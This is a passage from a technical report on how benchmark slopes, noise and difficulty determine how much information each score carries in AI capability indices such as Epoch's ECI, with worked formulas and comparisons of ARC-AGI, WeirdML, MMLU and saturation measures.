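This is 96% for the first benchmark and 20% for the second. The first ends up with a slope 2.9 times the typical slope, and the second with one 1.2 times the typical slope. A reader comparing the published slopes would think the first benchmark was far steeper, although the raw evidence supported the same slope for both.

New benchmarks are the most likely to have uncertain slopes. Ho and colleagues point out that few AI models do well on them at first, so most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. If an AI model with a capability score of 150 gets 2% on a new benchmark, the benchmark could have a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of about 169, or a slope of 0.08 and a difficulty of about 199. More scores near 2% from similar AI models wouldn't help much to distinguish between these possibilities. Until some AI models score in the middle of the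 range, the estimated slope depends heavily on the prior.

A prior can also overwhelm the data. Dhar and colleagues fitted the same answers with two standard methods, and the two sets of discriminations had an average correlation of 0.13. They concluded that the prior in one method had pushed the discriminations towards zero, and used the other method. Even with that method, the discriminations were closer together when they used half as many AI models, as one would expect if the prior had more influence.

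### Whether a steeper benchmark is more important

Near its difficulty, a steep benchmark turns a small gap in capability into a large gap in scores. It's tempting to conclude that steeper benchmarks are more important to the index. But this needs at least four more premises:

1. The AI models we want to compare have capabilities near the benchmark's difficulty.
2. Steeper benchmarks are not noisier, so a larger gap in scores is also a clearer one.
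3. No other benchmark in the index already supplies the same evidence.
4. The estimated slope is close to the true one.

The first premise is false for ARC-AGI and today's best AI models. ARC-AGI's curve is steeper than WeirdML's only between about 134 and 157 on the ECI scale. Above that, ARC-AGI's curve flattens while WeirdML's keeps rising. Between the last two record ECI scores, 169 and 174, the expected score rises by about four percentage points on WeirdML, from 87% to 91%, and by half a point on ARC-AGI.

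*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off between sensitivity and range. Someone writing 1,000 questions can give them all the same difficulty, which makes the benchmark very sensitive over a narrow range of capability, or vary the difficulty, which covers a wide range but leaves fewer questions at each level.

Discrimination can be very misleading on real benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) analysed the answers of 12 AI models to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. It used a four-parameter version of item response theory, which also allows for guessing and for questions that even excellent AI models get wrong. The table gives the averages for the two benchmarks with the highest discrimination and the three with the lowest.

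| Benchmark | Difficulty | Discrimination | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.24 | 1.58 | 0.0004 |
| GSM8K | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.0004 |
| MMLU | −0.84 | 1.20 | 0.0008 |
| TheoremQA | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.0013 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.0014 |

The three benchmarks with the lowest discrimination have the highest information of all 11, and the two with the highest discrimination have the lowest. This is largely because the best AI models were far too strong for most of the questions, with estimated abilities well above 3 when few questions had a difficulty above 1. When ability is that far above difficulty, a steep curve is almost flat while a shallow one is still rising, so the question with lower discrimination gives more information.

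Zhou and colleagues say that GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA separate AI models less well because the two benchmarks have low discrimination. The paper's own information figures suggest the opposite, at least for strong models. The estimates for individual questions must be very rough, since each question has four parameters and only 12 answers. The averages are probably more reliable, but they still depend on which 12 models took part.

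Zhou and colleagues also built smaller tests from these questions. On the 1,000 questions with the highest discrimination, the strong AI models all got practically the same score. When four weak AI models were included, the same questions produced a much wider spread of scores than the full set did, because they separated weak models from strong ones. Choosing the 1,000 most informative questions worked much better for ranking the strong models. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a ranking based on human preferences, compared with 0.24 for the full set. These figures are imprecise because there were only a handful of strong models, but the difference is large.

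The engineering questions in Humanity's Last Exam are a similar case, though there were only 18 of them. They had the lowest median discrimination of any subject, but Sharma and colleagues found that 69% of their information was at ability levels above zero, where only the two or three strongest AI models were. This was the highest share of any subject, because they were also the hardest questions.

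The second premise can fail even when capability is close to a benchmark's difficulty. ARC-AGI's slope is about 2.6 times WeirdML's, so if its scores were also three times as noisy, WeirdML would measure capability more precisely, even at a capability of 145. The third premise fails whenever the index includes a near-copy of a steep benchmark.

The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Dhar and colleagues shortened benchmarks to the most informative half of their questions, then checked whether the shorter versions ranked new AI models in the same order as the full ones. On MMLU, the typical rank correlation was 0.93 when they chose questions by difficulty alone and 0.83 when they also used discrimination. On the mathematics problems, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. The comparison is slightly biased against using discrimination, because the full benchmark's ranking counts every question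 equally. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who had more AI models and used priors to steady the estimates, got better results. They used discrimination and difficulty to choose 25 items that measure how strictly AI models refuse requests. On AI models not used to choose the items, the typical error was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items.

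## How much information a benchmark score carries

How well a steep benchmark measures an AI model's capability depends on where the model falls on the benchmark's curve and how noisy the scores are. Statisticians combine slope, position and noise into one quantity, information, which is the inverse of the variance of the resulting capability estimate. If a score yields a capability estimate with a standard error of 2 ECI points, its information is 1/2², or 0.25. With a standard error of 5 points, it is 0.04. Epoch AI's FAQ page *Epoch Capabilities Index* says that when the ECI launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon. An error of 5 points is therefore about the difference between an AI model that can handle one-hour tasks and one that can handle two-hour tasks.

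### From an error in the score to an error in capability

To turn a score into a capability estimate, we use the benchmark's curve to find the capability at which the expected score equals the actual one. An AI model that scores 60% on ARC-AGI gets an estimate of 147.3. If the model was lucky and should have scored 55%, the correct estimate was 146.4, so an error of five percentage points raised the estimate by about one ECI point. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a much lower slope, the same error raises the estimate by 2.6 points, from 147.9 to 150.5.

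In general, the error in capability is the error in the score divided by the steepness of the curve at that point. For the ECI's curve, the steepness is αμ(1 − μ), where *α* is the slope and *μ* is the expected score as a fraction. It is greatest at 50%, where it equals α/4. If the noise has a standard deviation of *τ*, the rest follows in three steps:

1. The standard error of the capability estimate is τ / [αμ(1 − μ)].
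2. Its variance is τ² / [αμ(1 − μ)]².
3. Information is the inverse of the variance, so information = [αμ(1 − μ)]² / τ².

Because steepness and noise are both squared, doubling the steepness or halving the noise makes a score four times as informative. A score also carries less information the further it is from the middle of the curve. At an expected score of 90%, a benchmark provides 13% of the information it provides at 50%, and at 99% it provides about 0.16%. The curve is symmetric, so the information at 10% is the same as at 90%, and the information at 1% is the same as at 99%.

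The calculation treats the curve as straight across the range of likely errors. This approximation is reasonable in the middle of the curve but poor near the ends, where a standard error of 100 points means only that the score is almost useless.

### Adding up the benchmarks

If the errors on different benchmarks are independent, their information adds up. Suppose ARC-AGI gives an AI model's capability as 147 with a standard error of 1.9, and WeirdML gives 155 with a standard error of 5. Their information is 0.276 and 0.04, or 0.316 in total. The best combined estimate weights each benchmark's estimate by its information, 87% for ARC-AGI and 13% for WeirdML, which gives a capability of 148 with a standard error of 1.8.

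This is as close as the ECI comes to having weights. For an AI model with capability *C*,

share of benchmark *b* = information from *b* at *C* / total information from all the benchmarks at *C*

Unlike a nominal weight, this share is specific to one AI model at one capability level. The same benchmark can supply most of the evidence about a weak AI model and none of the evidence about a strong one, and its share is zero for any AI model that has no result on it. A single figure for a benchmark's importance to the whole index therefore depends on which AI models are included in the average. Averaging over every AI model since 2023 will give a very different figure from averaging over only this year's best.

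The shares don't depend on the arbitrary units of the ECI, since stretching the scale changes every benchmark's information by the same factor. They do depend on the assumptions that errors are independent, which is false for benchmarks that test similar things, and that we know each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI estimates difficulty, slope and capability together and finds that the estimates are strongly correlated, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The gap should be largest for new benchmarks with few results.

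### Where the steeper benchmark falls behind

The table below compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, assuming both have constant noise of 10 percentage points. The figures were calculated for this report from Epoch's published slopes and difficulties, and Epoch does not report them itself.

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score, ARC-AGI | Expected score, WeirdML | Standard error from ARC-AGI | Standard error from WeirdML | More informative benchmark |
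|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 1.9 | 5.0 | ARC-AGI, 7 times |
| 150 | 72% | 59% | 2.4 | 5.2 | ARC-AGI, 5 times |
| 156.7 | 91% | 71% | 6.1 | 6.1 | tie |
| 165 | 98% | 83% | 30 | 8.8 | WeirdML, 12 times |
| 174 | 99.8% | 91% | 194 | 15 | WeirdML, about 170 times |

At the shared difficulty of 145.4, ARC-AGI is about 7 times as informative as WeirdML, which is the square of the ratio between their slopes. The two are equally informative about 11 points away, where their curves are equally steep. At the record score of 174, WeirdML is about 170 times as informative. If the index contained only these two benchmarks, ARC-AGI's share of the information would drop from 87% to 0.6% over less than 30 points, with no change to the benchmark itself. The best AI models improve by 14 points a year, so they cover that distance in about two years.

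ARC-AGI still provides 2.6 times as much information when summed over all capability levels, but that information is concentrated in a narrower range. With constant noise, this total is α/(6τ²), so a benchmark with a lower slope is informative over a wider range but provides less information overall.

Epoch says that performance on harder benchmarks "is more informative about general capability". This is usually true for today's best AI models, but equally difficult benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI and WeirdML, can still differ greatly in how informative they are.

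### Birnbaum's weights for right and wrong answers

For individual questions, the two-parameter version of item response theory does produce fixed weights. The result goes back to the statistician Allan Birnbaum in 1968. It follows from the formula that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use to estimate an AI model's ability from its answers. Let *u_j* be 1 if the AI model answers question *j* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *a_j* and *b_j* be the question's discrimination and difficulty. The logarithm of the probability of a whole set of answers is then

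C × Σ a_j u_j − Σ a_j b_j u_j − Σ ln(1 + e^(a_j(C − b_j)))

The best estimate of capability is the value of *C* that maximizes this. The second term doesn't contain *C*, so it doesn't affect the estimate, and the third doesn't contain the answers. The answers therefore affect the estimate only through the sum in the first term, Σ a_j u_j, to which each correct answer adds its question's discrimination. Setting the derivative to zero gives the capability at which the expected value of this sum equals its actual value.

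A question's weight depends on its discrimination, not its difficulty. Suppose three questions each have a discrimination of 0.3, with difficulties of 125, 145 and 165. An AI model that answers only the two easier questions correctly and one that answers only the two harder ones correctly both have a weighted sum of 0.6, so both get an estimate of 155. Now suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 145 but discriminations of 0.2 and 0.4. An AI model that answers only the first correctly gets an estimate of 142.9, while one that answers only the second correctly gets 147.1.

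Suppose all the AI models answer the same questions, and the questions don't differ in discrimination. In the statistical model that Hofmann and colleagues use, a correct answer to an easy question then affects the estimate as much as a correct answer to a hard one. They are wrong to write that the effects differ in this case. Difficulty does matter when AI models answer different questions, because getting half of a hard set right is better than getting half of an easy one.

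Although a question's weight is fixed, the information it provides still depends on ability in much the same way as before. That information is a²P(1 − P), where *a* is the question's discrimination and *P* is the probability of a correct answer. An easy question keeps its full weight when a strong AI model answers it, but a correct answer barely changes the estimate because it was almost certain. A careless mistake lowers the weighted sum by the question's full discrimination, just as a mistake on a hard question would. Changing one answer moves the estimate by roughly *a* divided by the total information from all the questions, whatever the question's difficulty. A question can therefore provide almost no information on average and still greatly change the estimate for the rare AI model that slips.

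None of this carries over directly to the ECI, because Epoch fits percentage scores on whole benchmarks. In a least-squares fit, each benchmark's influence on the fit is the gap between the actual and expected scores multiplied by the slope of the curve. The curve flattens near the benchmark's ceiling, so the benchmark's weight shrinks as an AI model approaches it. How much the weight should shrink depends on how the noise in the scores changes near the ceiling.

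### The noise in the new ECI

The original ECI used least squares, which is ideal when the noise follows a bell curve and has the same size on every benchmark and at every score. It therefore treated a gap of five percentage points as equally strong evidence on a reliable benchmark and an erratic one, and at 50% and 99%. Only slope and difficulty made some benchmarks more informative than others.

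Álvarez and Barry gave up both parts of that assumption when they moved the index to a Bayesian fit in November 2026. Each benchmark now has its own noise, *σ_b*, which is the standard deviation of scores around an expected score of 50%. At other expected scores,

standard deviation = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

With a *σ_b* of 10 percentage points, the noise is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Luck on a test with a fixed number of independent questions shrinks in the same way as the expected score approaches 100%, so *σ_b* can be converted into an equivalent number of questions, 1/(4σ_b²). A *σ_b* of 10 points gives 25 questions. Most benchmarks have many more, but *σ_b* covers everything that makes AI models of equal capability score differently, including special skills and how each was tested. Adding questions reduces only the part of *σ_b* that comes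 from luck.

Like the slopes, the noise levels have a prior. Epoch centres the typical noise on 10 points and the spread between benchmarks on a value that would put about two-thirds of them between 6 and 16.5 points. Information is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the noise, so a benchmark with 6 points of noise is about seven times as informative as an otherwise identical one with 16.5. The old method did not account for this difference.

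Epoch also replaced the bell curve with a Beta distribution, which covers only scores between 0% and 100%. A bell curve centred on 98% would give a substantial probability to scores above 100%. The Beta distribution also excludes scores of exactly 0% and 100%, which AI models do get, so Epoch clips the scores before fitting, raising any below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowering any above 99.9% to 99.9%.

The software draws thousands of complete sets of values for the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, with more plausible sets appearing more often. It starts with four runs of 1,000 draws each after a warm-up, and continues if the runs do not agree closely enough. The probability that one AI model is more capable than another is the fraction of draws in which its capability is higher. For example, the 72% probability that Bogaart and colleagues give for GPT-6 Astra being more capable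 than Claude Opus 5.5 would correspond to about 2,880 of 4,000 draws. The prior on capability is flat over a very wide range, so essentially all the information in these comparisons comes from benchmark scores. Epoch does not use release dates, developers' names or computing budgets.

The update barely changed most strong AI models' aggregate scores, but an individual benchmark can still count for much more or less than it did before. This is because moving weight between benchmarks that give similar results hardly changes the aggregate score.

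### ARC-AGI and WeirdML with the new noise

The change matters a great deal for ARC-AGI and WeirdML. Under a Beta distribution, the exact formula for information is

information = [αμ(1 − μ)φ]² × [ψ₁(μφ) + ψ₁((1 − μ)φ)], where φ = (1 − 4σ²) / (4σ²)

and *ψ₁* is the trigamma function, which most statistical software can compute. The second pair of brackets contains the variance of the score's log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), because a Beta fit uses the log-odds of a score where least squares uses the score itself.

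The next table again contains new calculations, for an AI model at 174. Both benchmarks are assumed to have a noise of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, at an expected score of 50%. That noise value is the centre of Epoch's prior, not an estimate for either benchmark.

| Assumption about noise | Standard error from ARC-AGI | Standard error from WeirdML | More informative benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
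| Constant | 194 | 15 | WeirdML, about 170 times |
| Smaller near 100%, in the simple formula | 19 | 8.6 | WeirdML, 5 times |
| Exact Beta formula | 4.8 | 7.9 | ARC-AGI, 2.8 times |
| Beta, with everything above 99.9% treated as one result | 11 | 7.9 | WeirdML, 2 times |

Taken at face value, the exact formula still makes ARC-AGI the more informative benchmark at a capability score of 174, even though the expected ARC-AGI score there is 99.8%. At 145.4, the exact formula gives almost the same result as assuming constant noise, with ARC-AGI about 7 times as informative, so the two methods disagree only near the benchmark's ceiling.

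Part of it is explained by noise, which at 174 falls to about 1 percentage point on ARC-AGI and 5.8 on WeirdML. Using these values in the simple formula reduces WeirdML's advantage from about 170 times to 5.

On the log-odds scale, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is as large a step as going from 50% to 91%. If scores really followed the Beta distribution and Epoch could record them exactly, the number of nines in an ARC-AGI score would be good evidence about capability. Under the formula, the information never falls below about α² as the expected score approaches 100%, so an ARC-AGI score would still measure capability with a standard error of 4.8 points for an AI model at 300, which is absurd.

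No real benchmark can measure those nines. With an expected score of 99.75% (rounded to 99.8% in the table) and this much noise, the Beta distribution puts half of all scores within one five-millionth of 100%. A benchmark would need millions of questions to tell such scores apart. Clipping also removes any differences above 99.9%, where about 83% of ARC-AGI scores should fall. The last row of the table counts all of these as a single result, "99.9% or more", which cuts ARC-AGI's information by more than 80% and puts WeirdML ahead of it again. Clipping makes almost no difference to WeirdML, because an AI model at 174 would almost never score above 99.9% on it.

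Epoch's method differs slightly from that row. Epoch clips a perfect score to 99.9%, and the fit treats this as an exact measurement, although we only know that the AI model did at least that well. Raising the limit to 99.99% would give the fit a different number for the same answers. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) pointed out this problem within two weeks of Epoch's change to its method. As a result of the clipping, a single perfect score can affect an AI model's estimated capability more than the evidence justifies.

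How much information a nearly saturated benchmark carries depends mostly on assumptions about noise, which the data can barely test. In the middle of the curve, different assumptions give nearly the same answer.

### Estimating information from real scores

The LessWrong post that compares benchmarks to sensors includes a toy calculation of this kind. It uses the slopes and difficulties from Epoch's public code, estimates each benchmark's noise from the gaps between actual and predicted scores, and assumes the noise is constant. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 gives an ECI of 161.6 with an error of 0.75 points, and 95% gives 176 with an error of 4 points. By these figures, the first score is about 28 times as informative as the second.

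The post warns readers to take the curves "with a huge grain of salt", partly because real noise tends to be smaller near the ends of the score range. The two estimates imply a slope of about 0.2 and noise of nearly 4 percentage points. If the noise shrinks in the way Epoch now assumes, the simple formula gives an error of about 1.7 points for a score of 95%, instead of 4. A score of 50% is still more informative, but only by a factor of about 5.

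Another reason the error of 0.75 points is probably too small is that FrontierMath scores helped determine the capabilities used to predict them. If a benchmark strongly influences the fit, the capabilities move towards its results, the gaps between predicted and actual scores shrink, and the benchmark looks less noisy than it is. In a fit with separate noise levels, this effect could reinforce itself, since a benchmark that looks less noisy gets more influence. Epoch's prior on noise should limit the effect by pulling extreme estimates back towards the typical level, but the effect can be larger for a benchmark with few results.

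Researchers who train AI models can measure part of the noise more directly, by comparing a model's scores near the end of training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similarly sized models, divided by the average score. It defines noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, one model's score varied by 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints, when it should hardly have changed.

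If a group of AI models spans *R* points of capability on a nearly straight part of the curve, the best and worst models' scores differ by about *R* times the steepness. Dividing this difference by the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio, which is about *R* times the square root of the information.

Heineman and colleagues tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts how reliably small AI models can be used to choose training data for large ones. Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that gave the best results. For each pair of 25 datasets, the team checked whether the small models trained on them scored in the same order as models with a billion parameters. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in how often the orders agreed. Neither signal nor noise alone was a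 good predictor. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had low noise but scores that were too close together, while ARC Challenge had widely spread scores but a lot of noise.

Heineman and colleagues also used small AI models to predict how a 13-billion-parameter model would score on 30 tasks. Noise in the larger model's score accounted for 43% of the variation in the prediction error. Four of the tasks had similar errors of 2–3% but very different noise. They argue that the low-noise results are more trustworthy, because a small error on a noisy task could easily be luck. They also found parts of benchmarks that had better signal-to-noise ratios than the whole, in some cases with fewer than half of the questions. Using these parts improved both kinds of prediction.

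The noise that Heineman and colleagues measure is much narrower than the noise in the ECI. It includes the variation in scores from one checkpoint to the next, which they found closely tracks the variation caused by random starting values and the order of the training data. It does not include differences in specialized skills. If some AI models are much better at reading images than their general capability would suggest, scores on an image benchmark will be more spread out. Heineman and colleagues would count that spread as signal, but it would be noise in the ECI. A benchmark can therefore be excellent for choosing training data and still carry little information about general capability.

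### Choosing questions by their information

Which questions are most informative depends on the AI model being tested, so Hofmann and colleagues give different models different questions. They first used the results of 102 AI models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six benchmarks. To test a new model, their method picks the question that is most informative at the model's estimated ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats until it reaches a set number of questions. Some computerised exams for students work the same way.

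They tested this on six AI models at 61 to 94 points during training and compared it with two simpler methods. The table gives two of their measures, averaged over benchmarks and AI models. Lower is better for both. Rank error is the distance between an AI model's actual rank on one benchmark and the rank predicted from another benchmark that tests the same ability. Step-to-step variation is how much the results fluctuate during training, relative to the overall improvement.

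| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Variation, 10 questions | Variation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Most informative questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, estimating ability accounts for nearly all of the reduction in rank error, and choosing questions by information accounts for all of the reduction in variation. The theory predicts this, because information measures precision and doesn't guarantee that the questions test the right thing. With 10 questions, each change reduces both rank error and variation, since ten random questions may include hardly any that suit the AI model.

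The method also avoids bad questions without anyone having to read them. In MMLU, random sets of 100 questions contained an average of 0.75 questions with wrong answer keys, compared with 0.01 in the sets chosen by information. Strong AI models often "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong, so its discrimination is low. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the method rarely chooses such a question.

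The number of questions needed for a given precision changed during training. For one AI model on HellaSwag, getting the standard error below the typical gap between neighbouring AI models on a public leaderboard took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 halfway through. A fixed set of questions is therefore larger than necessary at some stages and too small at others.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately. They also tried a single statistical model for all six benchmarks, with one ability for each AI model, but got worse results. The ECI makes the same simplification on a much larger scale, so a question that is very informative about mathematics, for example, may be less informative about the capability the ECI reports.

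Their method is least reliable for an AI model that is better than all those used to estimate the difficulties. If none of the earlier models could answer certain questions, the data cannot show which of those questions are hardest, so they all get about the same maximum difficulty. A new model that solves some of them is clearly better than the earlier models, but researchers can't estimate how much better until they refit the difficulties with results from stronger models.

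## Saturated benchmarks and benchmarks that are too hard

If no AI model or every AI model can answer a question, all models get the same score on it, so it doesn't help compare them. On many benchmarks, models answer almost no questions correctly at first and almost all of them correctly later.

Suppose two AI models are ten ECI points apart and take a 100-question test with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope. If their capabilities are 145 and 155, their expected scores are 48% and 88%, and the stronger model will almost certainly score higher. At 165 and 175, their expected scores are 98.4% and 99.8%. The expected gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 1.4, while the random variation in that gap shrinks only by a factor of four or five, because fewer answers are in doubt. The stronger model then scores higher about three times in four, and most of the remaining cases are ties. The curve is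 symmetric, so two models at about 116 and 126 are just as hard to tell apart.

Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. They also note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both do so well on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, that their scores would hardly differ.

### Saturated for whom

WinoGrande is still a reasonable test for weaker AI models. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, it has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimate capabilities of 2.28 for o1 and 2.51 for o3, which give expected WinoGrande scores of 90.7% and 92.5%, a gap of 1.8 points. Two AI models with capabilities of 0 and 0.23, the same distance apart, should score 50% and 55.7%, a gap about three times as wide.

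Saturation therefore depends on which AI models someone wants to compare. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, accordingly define a benchmark as saturated when the top AI models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top AI models are indistinguishable but score well below that, the benchmark is only stagnant, and a new kind of AI model may spread the scores out again.

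To measure saturation, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark and divide it by the standard error of that gap. Their index is

saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they move further apart. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, and 14 of those were above 0.9.

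The count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, to stop benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions from dominating. For a benchmark with 1,000 questions whose best and fifth-best scores are 90% and 88%, this gives an index of 0.94, or "very high", while the actual number of questions gives 0.13, or "low". When Akhtar and colleagues tried both versions, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five classes, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the labels.

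The formula also omits the ceiling that the definition includes. On a 1,000-question benchmark where the top five AI models score between 0% and 1%, the index is 0.73. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low, and that stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart in practice.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for what makes benchmarks saturate. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the standard error in the formula falls as the number of questions rises. They named ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had stayed unsaturated for years, but an AI model at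 the current record should score 99.8% on it by the ECI's curve.

### Whether harder benchmarks are more informative

The next table compares three invented benchmarks that differ only in difficulty, to test Epoch AI's statement that harder benchmarks are more informative. Each has a slope of 0.2 and noise that shrinks towards both ends of the score range. Each figure is the amount of information in a score, as a percentage of what the same benchmark would provide for an AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

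| Benchmark's difficulty | AI model at 130 | AI model at 160 | AI model at 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 100% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 160 | 1% | 100% | 22% |
| 190 | 0.002% | 1% | 15% |

When two benchmarks have the same slope and noise, the one whose difficulty is closer to the AI model's capability is more informative. For the AI model at 130, the easiest benchmark is by far the most informative. For the one at 160, the middle benchmark gives a hundred times as much information as the easiest, and switching to the hardest loses all of that gain. Even for an AI model at the record score of 174, the hardest benchmark is slightly less informative than the middle one.

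Epoch's statement is true of the best AI models whenever most of the benchmarks are too easy for them, which is common because the ECI includes many old tests. It isn't a general rule. The same page explains that Epoch added old benchmarks because a wider range of difficulties gives more precise capability estimates, which suggests that harder benchmarks aren't always better.

A score of 50% measures an AI model's capability equally well whether the benchmark is extremely hard, which means the model is extremely capable, or easy, which means it is weak. The hard benchmark seems more informative because a 50% score on it is more exciting, but most AI models that take it will score near zero, which reveals little about how capable they are.

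### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

Scores near zero also make a benchmark's difficulty hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because most scores on new benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve. They had estimated that the hardest benchmarks were far beyond the best AI models of late 2025, but part of that gap may be due to this overestimate.

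They don't explain why the estimated difficulty should be too high, but the shape of the curve is one reason. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.21 and an AI model with a capability of 150 should score 2% on it, so its difficulty is about 169. If luck adds 1.9 percentage points, the score is 3.9% and the estimated difficulty is 165. If luck subtracts 1.9 points, the score is 0.1% and the estimated difficulty is 183. The first error lowers the estimate by about 3 points and the second raises it by about 14, so the estimate is too high on average.

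Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty can also inflate capability scores. If the fit puts this benchmark's difficulty at 183 and a new AI model then scores 50% on it, that result alone implies a capability of 183, when the correct value is 169. The AI model's results on other benchmarks lower its estimated capability, and refitting lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty to match. How quickly this happens depends on how many other results the AI model has.

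The warning concerns the original least-squares fit. In the new Bayesian fit, Epoch raises a score of zero to 0.1% and treats it as an exact measurement. With noise of 0.1 at the midpoint, the benchmark's most likely difficulty is then the one that gives an expected score of about 1%, so scores of zero no longer push the estimated difficulty up without limit. But this limit comes from the choice of 0.1% as the lowest permitted score, which is unrelated to how hard the questions are.

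### When the real ceiling is below 100%

At the top of the range, the main practical problem is wrong answer keys, which cap the score. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They found 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions. The wrong keys make up 1.2% of the questions tested, so a perfect AI model would score no more than 98.8% on them.

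A cap like that matters little while AI models score 60%, but it can determine their ranking once they all score above 95%. *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports on a method for finding flawed questions with 84% precision. After the researchers corrected one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

In a fitted index, the damage from wrong answer keys depends on how the statistical model treats scores below the curve. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and a strong AI model scores 97% where the curve predicts 99.9%. The shortfall pulls the AI model's estimated capability down. The strength of this pull is the rate at which the fit would improve as the estimate is lowered. The final estimate is where the pulls from all the benchmarks cancel out.

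For least squares with constant noise *τ*, a score *s* and an expected score *μ*,

pull = (s − μ) × αμ(1 − μ) / τ²

For the Beta noise in the new ECI,

pull = αμ(1 − μ)φ × [ln(s / (1 − s)) − ψ(μφ) + ψ((1 − μ)φ)]

where *ψ* is the digamma function and *φ* is 24 when the noise at the midpoint is 0.1. The bracket compares the log-odds of the score with the average log-odds that the Beta distribution predicts. The table gives new calculations from these formulas, which are not figures that Epoch has published. Each pull is a percentage of the pull from a 10-point shortfall at the midpoint of the same curve.

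| Expected score | Actual score | Downward pull, least squares | Downward pull, Beta noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 100%, clipped to 99.9% | none | 38% |

Under least squares, the shortfall hardly affects the AI model's estimated capability, because the curve is almost flat at 99.9% and changing the estimate would barely improve the fit. Under Beta noise, the same shortfall pulls on the estimate about 40% as hard as a far larger one in the middle of the curve. If the AI model's other results give its capability with a standard error of 2 ECI points, and the benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope, the score of 97% lowers the estimate by about 0.8 points under Beta noise and about 0.002 points under least squares.

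The last row shows that a perfect score also pulls the AI model down, nearly as strongly as a score of 97% does. When the expected score is 99.9%, the Beta distribution predicts that most scores will be far closer to 100% than 99.9% is. Epoch clips a perfect score to 99.9%, so it counts as a low score. Correcting the answer keys alone would therefore remove very little of the pull. Epoch would also have to treat a perfect score as "99.9% or more", which would turn the pull slightly upwards.

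The pull also does not fade as AI models improve. Under Beta noise, it levels off at about the benchmark's slope, *α*, however far capability rises above difficulty. It affects only AI models with a score on the benchmark, so a strong AI model that was never tested on an old benchmark has an advantage over an equally capable one that was.

These calculations hold the benchmark's curve fixed, but a real fit can adjust the curve to the cap. If 3% of the answer keys were wrong on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's true difficulty and slope, an AI model at 150 should get 70% and one at 170 should get 96.5%. An ordinary curve through those two points has a slope of 0.12 instead of 0.21. The benchmark would then seem to separate AI models less sharply than it does in the middle of its range, and more sharply than it does at the top. A fit to many scores would probably give a slope between 0.12 and 0.21.

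The data give little basis for deciding how much such scores should count. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, in place of the S-shaped curve. With the straight line, a score of 97% has no influence on the estimates once the expected score has reached 100%. The straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-shaped curve for 86.4%, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well.

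### Rescaling the scores

If researchers know the highest and lowest scores that make sense, they can stretch the range between them:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) / (highest attainable score − guessing score)

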